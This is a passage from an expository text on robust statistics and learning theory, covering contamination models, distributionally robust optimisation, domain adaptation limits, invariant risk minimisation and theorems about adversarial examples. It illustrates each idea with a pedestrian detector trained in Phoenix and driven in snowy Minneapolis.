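Huber's contamination model, from 1964, describes data that are mostly sound. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from the distribution $P$ that the statistician wants to learn about, and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$, so the observed data follow

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

Suppose a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, takes 100 readings of the distance to a parked van. Ninety-nine are 10 m and one is 1,000 m. The mean is 19.9 m and the median is 10 m. If the false reading were a million metres, the mean would be about 10 km and the median would still be 10 m.

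The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone must control to push the estimate as far off as they like. For the mean of 100 readings it is 1%, since one reading is enough, and it falls towards zero as the number of readings grows. For the median it is 50%.

Corruption below the breakdown point still causes some error. If true readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and 10% of all readings are false and much too long, the median ends up 1.4 cm too high. Taking more readings doesn't remove this bias. No other estimator can do better in general, because vans at two distances 2.8 cm apart can produce exactly the same mixture of true and false readings, and any estimate must then be wrong by at least 1.4 cm for one of them.

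In falling snow, flakes reflect some of the pulses, and those readings are too short. The median is still roughly the distance to the van as long as most pulses reach it. If 60% hit flakes, the median is the distance to a snowflake. The company therefore needs to know in advance that fewer than half of the readings will be corrupted, and preferably far fewer.

### Corruption in many dimensions

Corruption is much harder to spot in a detector's data, where thousands of numbers describe each image. Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ numbers per image, and in sound data they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical image then lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d} = 100$ from the mean. Someone who controls 1% of the data can place all of those points where every coordinate equals 1. That location is also 100 away from the mean, and none of its coordinates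 is unusual. But because the false points all lie in the same direction, they move the mean of the whole dataset by 1% of 100, which is 1.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help. Each median moves by only 0.013, but over 10,000 coordinates these shifts combine into a distance of 1.3. Both errors grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

Statisticians had long known of estimators that avoid this growth, such as the Tukey median, a point chosen so that every plane through it leaves as much of the data as possible on either side. But the Tukey median is hard to compute in high dimensions. Minimum volume ellipsoids, which estimate the spread of the data, are also hard to compute, and according to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), heuristics for computing them work poorly in high dimensions.

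Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found fast algorithms with an error that does not depend on $d$. Their filter relies on the fact that a small group of false points can move the mean a long way only by lying far out in a common direction, which increases the variance in that direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data moves the mean by $\Delta$, those points lie on average about $\Delta/\varepsilon$ out along the direction of the shift. They therefore add roughly

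$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance. In the example that is $1/0.01 = 100$, where sound data would have a variance of 1. The dimension does not appear in the formula.

The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most, which is the top eigenvector of a matrix computed from them. If the variance there is close to what uncorrupted data would produce, the algorithm returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it discards points that lie suspiciously far out in that direction and starts again. Diakonikolas and his co-authors prove that the filter rejects some of the corrupted points and almost none of the uncorrupted ones. They also give a slower version that reduces the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them.

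For normally distributed data with unknown mean and covariance, the filter recovers the whole distribution with an error of order $\varepsilon \log^{3/2}(1/\varepsilon)$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to any one event. It needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithms, which is a trillion in the example above. The share of corrupted data that earlier fast algorithms could tolerate shrank as the dimension grew. Wang and colleagues therefore date efficient robust statistics in high dimensions to about 2016, half a century after Huber.

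The filter depends on assumptions about uncorrupted data, because it compares the measured variance with the variance such data should have. The theorems cover normal distributions and a few other families. Street images belong to none of these, but an engineer might apply the filter to numbers that a network computes from the images.

A worse problem for the company is that the guarantee concerns the sound majority of the data, which here comes from Phoenix. Robust statistics treats rare data as probably wrong, but data from rare driving conditions are often correct. Suppose the fleet once drove through a freak hailstorm and 0.1% of its images show white ground. Because these images all differ from the rest in a similar way, a filter may discard them as corruption, although they are the company's most useful images for Minneapolis.

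### The worst distribution within reach

The contamination formula can also describe future driving, with snowy images as the arbitrary part. The overall failure rate then rises with the share of snowy images, as with the brake on icy roads. Without further knowledge, the company must assume that the detector fails on every snowy image. A better bound requires an assumption about how much snow can degrade the detector's performance.

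Distributionally robust optimisation builds such an assumption into the training. The designer picks a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that might occur and then looks for the decision $x$, here the detector's adjustable numbers, that solves

$$\min_x \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)].$$

$Z$ is an image with its correct label, $\ell$ is the loss (how badly the detector does on it), and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under the distribution $P$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024; published in *Acta Numerica* in 2025) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a vendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Most modern work instead considers all distributions within a fixed distance of the training data.

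Whether the set of distributions can include snow depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how much probability two distributions give to the same cases. Around a finite collection of training images, every distribution within a finite divergence is a reweighting of those images. A designer can use such a set to prepare for more dusk or more rain than the training data contained, but a snowy scene that never occurred in the data has probability zero throughout the set. To a first approximation, the worst-case loss over the set is the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the loss's standard deviation, so the method disfavours a detector that does very well on most images and very badly on a few.

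The Wasserstein distance does allow new images. It is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, moving an example by a distance $s$ raises the loss by at most $Ls$. Averaging over all the examples gives, for every distribution $P$ within a radius $r$ of the training distribution $\hat{P}$,

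$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell] + rL.$$

Let the loss be the detector's error, in metres, when it estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Suppose this error depends only on the image's contrast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rises by at most 4 m per unit of contrast lost. The error averages 0.5 m in Phoenix. If snow lowers the contrast of every image by 0.3, the average error in Minneapolis is at most $0.5 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.7$ m. If only one image in ten is snowy, a radius of $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ is enough, and the bound drops to 0.62 m. The guarantee covers only the overall average, so the error on the snowy images may still average 1.7 m.

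Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is exact for convex losses if the data can take any value, so nobody can tighten it in general. They also point out that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable in the worst case, even for some simple convex losses.

### How large a radius

One way to choose the radius is to make it large enough that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. For data with $d > 2$ dimensions, the required radius shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for ten dimensions and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. This rate is essentially the best possible for distributions in general. For linear prediction models, statisticians have found arguments in which the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, so four times the data halves it.

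These calculations all concern the difference between a sample and its source. If the company collects more images in Phoenix, it can justify a smaller radius because it knows Phoenix better. But the distance between the Phoenix and Minneapolis data stays the same, so the smaller set may no longer include Minneapolis. The company needs knowledge about snow to choose a radius that covers it.

Setting the radius $r$ too large can lead the company to choose the worse detector. Suppose detector A has an average error of 0.5 m in Phoenix and a Lipschitz constant of 4, while detector B has an average error of 1 m and a constant of 1. Their worst-case errors are $0.5 + 4r$ and $1 + r$, which are equal at $r = 1/6$. Above that radius the method selects B, which has twice A's average error when conditions have not changed. If the company sets $r = 0.3$ out of caution and the real shift turns out to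 be 0.05, B's average error is at least 0.95 m, while A's would have been at most 0.7 m.

With raw images, no radius gives an acceptable trade-off. If snow changes half the pixels in a million-pixel image by 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the straight-line distance between the original and the snowy image is $0.4\sqrt{500{,}000}$, or about 283. Painting a pedestrian out of the picture might change 4,000 pixels by the same amount, a distance of about 25. So a radius large enough for snow also includes a distribution in which every pedestrian is invisible but the correct label is still "pedestrian", and no detector can do well on that distribution. The designer needs a distance that counts snow as a small change and a vanished pedestrian as a large one, but defining one requires already knowing much of what the detector is meant to learn.

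In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025), the designer specifies a region of changes for every example that the predictor should withstand. The main case is support vector regression, which fits a band around a line or curve and predicts that new values will fall inside it. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new example falls outside the band under at least one change in its region. The paper bounds this risk from above and below with a statistic of the training set alone, using no extra test data and almost no assumptions about the distribution. The designer can also train against a handful of sampled changes and still get valid bounds for the whole region.

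One of their illustrations is a driverless car that learns traffic warning signs from photographs taken in a room and then must recognise a stickered sign on the street. For the Phoenix detector, the risk bound would also hold in Minneapolis if every snowy scene were a Phoenix scene altered within the region. If a share $\beta$ of the snowy scenes were not, the company would have to add $\beta$ to the bound. The company would still have to specify a region that contains the changes snow makes to an image. The theory covers support vector methods and related optimisation problems, but not the training of a deep network.

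### From an error rate in Phoenix to one in the snow

Many changes to an image make no difference to any detector the company might use. This suggests measuring the distance between Phoenix and Minneapolis by its effect on detectors instead of on pixels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. Let $H$ be the set of detectors that the training could produce. For any detector $h$ in $H$, its error $\epsilon_T(h)$ in the target domain, Minneapolis, satisfies

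$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the detector's error in the source domain, Phoenix, which the company can measure with its labelled images. The divergence term $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of detectors in $H$, between how often the two disagree in Phoenix and how often they disagree in Minneapolis. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of Phoenix and Minneapolis errors that any single detector in $H$ achieves.

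To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the detector that achieves $\lambda$. In Minneapolis, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By definition, their rate of disagreement in Minneapolis exceeds their rate in Phoenix by at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$. In Phoenix, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if $h$ errs on 1% of images in Phoenix, $h^*$ errs on 1% in Phoenix and 2% in Minneapolis, and the divergence term is 5%, then $h$ errs on at most 9% of images in Minneapolis.

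The company can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell the two cities apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. A network can easily learn to recognise white ground, so snow produces a large divergence. If two detectors in $H$ disagree on exactly the snowy images, the divergence term is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. A smaller set $H$ would reduce the divergence but may increase $\lambda$, because it contains fewer detectors that might work in both cities.

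Estimating the divergence also adds a sampling error to the bound. This error depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings the detectors in $H$ can fit. With a VC dimension of a million and a billion unlabelled images from each city, the error is still about 0.83.

The company cannot measure $\lambda$ without labelled images from the snow, since $\lambda$ includes an error rate there. People who can recognise a pedestrian in Phoenix can also do so in Minneapolis, but this doesn't guarantee that $\lambda$ is small. The networks in $H$ work from one particular camera, and if slush covers the lens, they may all perform poorly.

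If the company can label snowy images, it can measure the detector's error directly and has little need for the bound. About 18,000 randomly chosen labelled images are enough to measure a fixed detector's error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the network's size. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how to weight a small number of labelled target examples against a large number of source examples during training. The best weighting depends on the divergence and on the sizes of both samples.

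### Why a cleverer algorithm does not help

The bound applies to a detector regardless of how the company trained it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no method can avoid the last two terms by studying unlabelled snowy images. This holds even under covariate shift, which means that the images change but the correct answer for any given image does not. In that case, neither a small divergence nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own.

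A toy version of their example shows what goes wrong when $\lambda$ is large. All images are ranked by brightness, from 1 to 2,000. The odd-ranked images come from Phoenix and contain no pedestrians, while the even-ranked images come from snowy streets and all contain pedestrians. The available detectors report a pedestrian whenever the brightness is below some threshold. Covariate shift holds, since no image has two different labels. The divergence term is only 0.001, because any range of ranks contains almost equal numbers of odd and even ones. Yet a detector that is perfect in Phoenix misses every pedestrian in the snow. Unlabelled data cannot reveal the problem, however much there is, because the images would look the same if the snowy streets were empty.

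Suppose that $\lambda$ is zero but the snowy images look like nothing in Phoenix. Many of them show upright white shapes at the roadside. One detector in $H$ treats all such shapes as people and another treats them all as posts. Both are perfect in Phoenix, where there are no white shapes. Whichever is right, $H$ contains a detector that works in both cities, but the company has no way to tell which one it is. If the correct answer for every snowy image depends on such a shape, any detector will be wrong at least half the time either when the shapes are all people or when they are all posts. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarises formal theorems with a similarly bad result, in which the error can exceed one half with a probability that also exceeds one half.

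*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, includes a proposition of this kind called "support mismatch". The obstacle is the same as in the original theorems sixteen years earlier: making two sets of images look statistically alike cannot supply labels for cases about which the source data contain no information.

Engineers have two popular ways of using unlabelled target images. One is to give more weight to Phoenix images that resemble the new conditions, perhaps pale, overcast scenes. If half of all snowy images resemble a type that makes up one in 100,000 Phoenix images, each image of that type gets a weight of 50,000. In a training set of a million, ten images then determine half of the result. If no Phoenix images resemble snow, there are none to give more weight to. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues also describe pairs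 of tasks that look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

The other method trains a network to compute features from which a second network cannot tell the two cities apart, in the hope that a detector built on them will work equally well in both. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but adaptation still fails. Adaptation can fail this way when pedestrians are more common in one city than in the other. Suppose 30% of Phoenix images contain a pedestrian but only 5% of snowy ones do, because people stay at home. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the detector reports a pedestrian equally often in both. Its error rates in the two cities must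 then add up to at least 25%, so a detector with 1% error in Phoenix has at least 24% in the snow. Matching the features more closely cannot help, because the matching causes the error.

Unlabelled images have some provable value. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled images from the target, and the number of labelled source images needed then falls to what ordinary learning would require.

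All these impossibility results concern the worst task that fits the assumptions. In real snow, people and posts are not arranged to fool a detector, and experiments have found that trained networks often keep much of their accuracy under natural shifts. But the company has no way to know whether its detector will do so before it drives there. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a modest use for the theory, making a guarantee falsifiable by tying it to a test of the divergence. The car could run such a test on its own camera images and stop relying on the guarantee when they no longer resemble those from Phoenix. Passing the test would not confirm the guarantee, however, because in the brightness example the divergence was tiny and the detector was still useless.

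### Learning what stays the same

If the company has labelled data from several places, it can look for patterns that hold in all of them. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed a way to do this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their motivating example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. The cow's shape predicts the label everywhere, but how well the background predicts it varies from place to place.

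Let $R^e$ be the average loss in training environment $e$, such as one city in one season. The method looks for features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of them that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

In other words, the same classifier has to be the best one for these features in every environment. A network that relied on pasture would violate this condition if pasture were a stronger clue in one environment than in another, because the best weight on it would then differ between environments. Exact solutions are hard to compute, so Arjovsky and his co-authors add a penalty that grows when a small change to $w$ would improve the result in any single environment.

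They tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to classify each digit as low or high, and they made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network relied on colour and classified about 17% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 67% for the invariant method.

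Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski examined when this works in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while for $d_e$ others the relation changes between environments. With linear classifiers, the method recovers the invariant solution if there are more than $d_e$ sufficiently different training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, a solution that uses the environment-dependent features can satisfy the condition and achieve a lower training loss than the invariant one, in which case the method selects it.

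An example with two background features shows why. More people walk on sunny days, so bright pavement and sharp shadows are both clues that a pedestrian is present. Suppose their average strengths are 2 and 1 in Phoenix and 1 and 2 in Los Angeles, with equal noise. Each clue's strength differs between the cities, but the strengths add up to 3 in both, so a detector that uses the sum of the clues appears invariant. In Minneapolis, where the brightest ground is fresh snow and few people are out, the strengths might be −2 and −1, and a higher sum would then indicate that a pedestrian is less likely. A third training city with strengths 1 and 1 would have revealed the mistake, because the strengths there add up to 2, and no other combination of the two clues is equally strong in all three training cities.

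Each additional background feature adds another way to find such a combination, and ruling it out takes another environment. If 10,000 background features vary, the theorem requires more than 10,000 environments, while a company with data from ten cities in four seasons has 40. The result is worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and his co-authors construct a detector that incurs almost no penalty and behaves like the invariant solution on nearly all training data, but relies on the changeable features when the test conditions differ enough from the training conditions.

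The idea of invariance comes from causal inference, and theorists have since linked robustness to causal models more generally. The method could give the company a guarantee in Minneapolis only if the company knew that some features of a pedestrian keep the same relation to the label in snow, and that its training environments differ enough to identify those features. Data from Phoenix alone provide only one environment, so the invariance condition requires only a good fit to Phoenix, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

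## Proofs about small changes to a classifier's input

Changes to an image far smaller than those made by snow can cause a classifier to fail. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks misclassify images after changes too small for a person to see, and that several networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. Theorists have since proved several results about these adversarial examples, some of which seem to show that they are unavoidable. Each proof assumes something about the images, the labels or the learner, and these assumptions may not hold for images of real streets.

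### Many tiny changes that add up

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of $n = 150{,}528$ numbers between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the sum is above or below zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered an adversary who raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction, and it moves by

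$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If $\epsilon$ is 0.005, slightly more than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the sum moves by 753 times the average weight. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel. With weights of similar size, the sum then typically moves by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 2 times the average weight.

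For an image with values of about 0.5 and weights whose signs are unrelated to it, the sum is typically about 194 times the average weight. The aligned change is nearly four times as large and can easily reverse the label, while random noise that changes each value by the same amount changes the sum by about 1%.

Goodfellow and his co-authors guessed that neural networks behave almost linearly over such short distances, because engineers design them that way to make training easier. This guess led to the fast gradient sign method, in which the attacker computes how the network's loss responds to each input value and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST digits altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which people can still read, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on images with random changes of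 the same size reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a line through an image. The output bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one, so the networks were not linear over the distance of the attack. This refutes the explanation as originally stated, but thousands of small effects may still add up in the same way, because a function can bend many times and still keep rising.

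The linear account also doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable. Goodfellow and his co-authors pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that is flat around every training image while still giving different images different labels. Proving a limit on the robustness of every classifier requires a different argument.

### When every image is close to an error

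*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which a classifier must tell whether a point in $d$-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. It proves that if the classifier gets even a small share of the inner sphere wrong, the average point on that sphere is close to a misclassified point.

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality, which implies that among all regions of a given area on a sphere, a round cap is on average the farthest from the other points. In high dimensions, though, even a cap is close to almost every point. The coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, for any choice of north pole. A cap that covers 1% of the area begins only $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ above the equator.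 With $d = 150{,}528$, this is 0.006, and a set of errors with any other shape is even closer on average. For an image with values of about 0.5, the same relative distance corresponds to a change of 0.003 in each value, less than one brightness step. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance.

When Gilmer and his co-authors trained three networks on the spheres, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that the theorem allows for each network's error rate. The networks were therefore fragile because they made any errors at all, rather than because their boundaries were strangely shaped.

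The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for the spheres. It measures each point's distance from the centre and splits the classes at 1.15, which gives perfect accuracy and tolerates any change smaller than 0.15. A classifier can also be learned from examples without being given this rule. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links points that are less than a certain distance apart. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is at least about 1.64 from nearly all others, so a suitable threshold links the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. However, it is extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on the spheres when the dimension is large.

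Street images do not lie on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for the cube of all possible images with values between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a label to at most half of the cube, then the share of the cube that has this label and lies farther than $r$ from every other label is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} e^{-\pi r^2}.$$

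For $r = 2$, roughly a change of 0.005 in every value, this is less than two in a million. If every image in the cube were equally likely, nearly all images with that label would therefore have an adversarial example at this distance.

Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, and the theorem accounts for this by multiplying the bound by $U$, the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. If the images of pedestrians filled a region half as wide as the cube in each direction, $U$ would be $2^{150{,}528}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing until $r$ reached about 182. That is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, which is about 158. For real photographs, the theorem may therefore not guarantee that adversarial examples exist within a small distance of the original image.

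How one measures a small change also matters. If the adversary may change each value by at most 0.005, a rule based only on whether one particular value exceeds 0.5 keeps its label on 99% of the cube. Shafahi and his co-authors found that, for such limits on individual values, their bound becomes useless when the dimension is large.

Another use of isoperimetry avoids assumptions about which images are likely, because the randomness comes from noise that the experimenter adds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the fact that, among regions with equal probability under normally distributed noise, one bounded by a flat plane has the least probability close around it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value of a real photograph moves it a distance of about 39. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then at least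 half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A company that finds a 1% error rate in heavy sensor noise can therefore conclude that adversarial examples exist near many of those noisy images, but not that any are similarly close to the original photograph, which is far from nearly all of the copies.

Other proofs restrict the type of network instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies image networks with random weights and cites work by Vardi, Melamed and others showing that trained networks of depth two also have adversarial examples.

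### When accurate clues are easy to reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust.

In one version of their task, a detector must decide whether there is a pedestrian. The correct answer $y$ is $+1$ if there is and $-1$ if there isn't. The detector gets one strong clue, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $y$ 95% of the time. It also gets 150,527 weak clues, each equal to $\eta y$ plus independent noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 0.0077$. Any single weak clue is barely better than a coin toss, but their average has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

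An adversary who can change each clue by $2\eta$, or about 0.015, can turn every weak clue's average from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$. The weak clues from a street with a pedestrian then look exactly like those from an empty street. The strong clue hardly moves. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that if a detector has an ordinary error rate $\delta$ and the strong clue is right with probability $p$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

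$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Here $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a detector with 99.87% ordinary accuracy is right at most about 2.5% of the time under attack. A detector that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

The reason is that the strong and weak clues point to different answers in about 5% of ordinary images, and a detector can exceed 95% accuracy only by relying on the weak clues in most of those images. The attack makes the clues conflict in 95% of images, where a detector that relies on the weak ones gives the wrong answer. More data or a larger network cannot help, because the theorem applies to every possible detector.

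### When robust classifiers exist but are costly to learn

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied a more hopeful case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their main model, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more examples than learning one that is accurate but not necessarily robust.

Suppose each example has 150,528 values, on a scale unrelated to brightness. For each value, one class averages $+1$ and the other $-1$, and every value has added noise with a standard deviation of 10. A learner can build a linear classifier from one labelled example by using its values as the weights, with the signs reversed if the example belongs to the negative class. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over so many values, and the classifier gets about 99.99% of new examples right.

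If an adversary can move each value by up to 0.5, the noise in the weights no longer cancels, because the adversary can choose the sign of every change to match the sign of the weight. The one-example classifier then fails almost every time. Averaging about 30 examples reduces the noise enough for about 99.9% accuracy under attack.

Schmidt and his co-authors proved that a better learning algorithm cannot remove the gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary learning and for robust learning. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) gives the gap as a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input, for adversaries who may change every value by a limited amount. The result holds when the noise grows with $d$ just slowly enough for ordinary learning to remain possible from very few examples. A company may therefore have enough images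 to train a detector that is accurate on ordinary images, but far too few to train a robust one. The factor for its own task could be larger or smaller than in this model.

Finding a robust classifier can require too much computation even when there is enough data. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019), Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee and colleagues constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a very broad class can find one. A simple linear rule also classifies the data well, though small changes to the input defeat it.

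The proof applies to statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages, such as the average brightness of all images with a pedestrian. Many standard learning methods can work this way. In the proof, the robust difference between the classes lies in a few directions of a high-dimensional space, and the data look normally distributed in all the others. An average reveals the difference only if it involves nearly the right direction, and there are exponentially many directions to try, so the search takes too long. Bubeck, Lee and their co-authors showed that such tasks exist, but nobody has shown that recognising pedestrians is one of them.

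### Whether real images fit the theorems

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues replied to the claims of an unavoidable trade-off. They measured how close images of different classes are to each other in several standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, turning any training image into one from another class requires changing at least one value by about 0.21. Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 0.031.

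If any two images of different classes differ by at least $2r$ in at least one pixel value, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest real image is accurate and robust. If an adversary changes each pixel value of an image by less than $r$, the result is still within $r$ of the original and more than $r$ away from every image of another class, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.1, three times the change usually allowed in robustness tests.

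This removes the assumption behind the pedestrian example of Tsipras et al., that a small change can make the two classes look alike. It also makes it possible to avoid the sphere theorem's conclusion, because a classifier without errors can exist. The results on sample size and computation still hold, because they concern tasks where a robust classifier exists but is hard to find.

The measured separation could result from having too few images, because any modest collection of images is spread out in a space of thousands of dimensions. Images of random noise, labelled by tossing a coin, would also be well separated, even though nobody could learn to predict their labels. Yang and colleagues found similar distances between test and training images, which makes it less likely that the separation is an accident of the training set. But a larger collection could contain closer pairs, and such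 pairs probably exist in driving. A distant pedestrian in thick fog, for example, may differ from a post by less than the camera's noise.

If accurate and robust classifiers exist, something must explain why training doesn't find them. Andrew Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suggested an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. Because a useful but non-robust feature predicts the label, a network trained only for accuracy will tend to use it, even though a small change to the image can reverse it. The weak clues in the pedestrian example are features of this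 kind.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by altering each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then replacing its label with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

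To a human, almost all the labels in the new training set were wrong. The visible content of the pictures did not help predict them, so the network must have learned from the slight alterations. Since what it learned also worked on untouched photographs, the alterations must have contained patterns that occur in real photographs of cats. This would also explain why one altered image can fool many networks, because networks trained on similar data pick up the same patterns.

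Preetum Nakkiran showed in a published comment that not all adversarial examples arise from useful but fragile features. He constructed some that do not fool other networks and that teach a new network nothing useful about real images, so they appear to be defects of the network they fool. Ilyas and his co-authors had established that useful but fragile features account for some adversarial examples, but not what share, which may differ between networks.

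### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes size

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can in principle fit every label, because $n$ unknowns are usually enough to solve $n$ equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the labels *smoothly* takes about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the input.

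More precisely, suppose the inputs have been scaled to a length of about 1 and the labels contain some random errors. Then, with high probability, every network with $p$ parameters that fits the $n$ training labels more closely than the random errors should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

This leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on the amount of noise and the closeness of the fit.

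The proof begins with a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen independently of the data. The labels are $+1$ or $-1$ at random. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the space. This is isoperimetry again, and it implies that the outputs of $f$ vary around their average by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$. So $f$ cannot be near $+1$ on many inputs and near $-1$ on many others. For a random input, at least one of these two outcomes has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, and the chance that $f$ fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

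Training picks the best function from a large family, which improves the odds. But a family with $p$ parameters contains only about $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably from each other, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore at most about

$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

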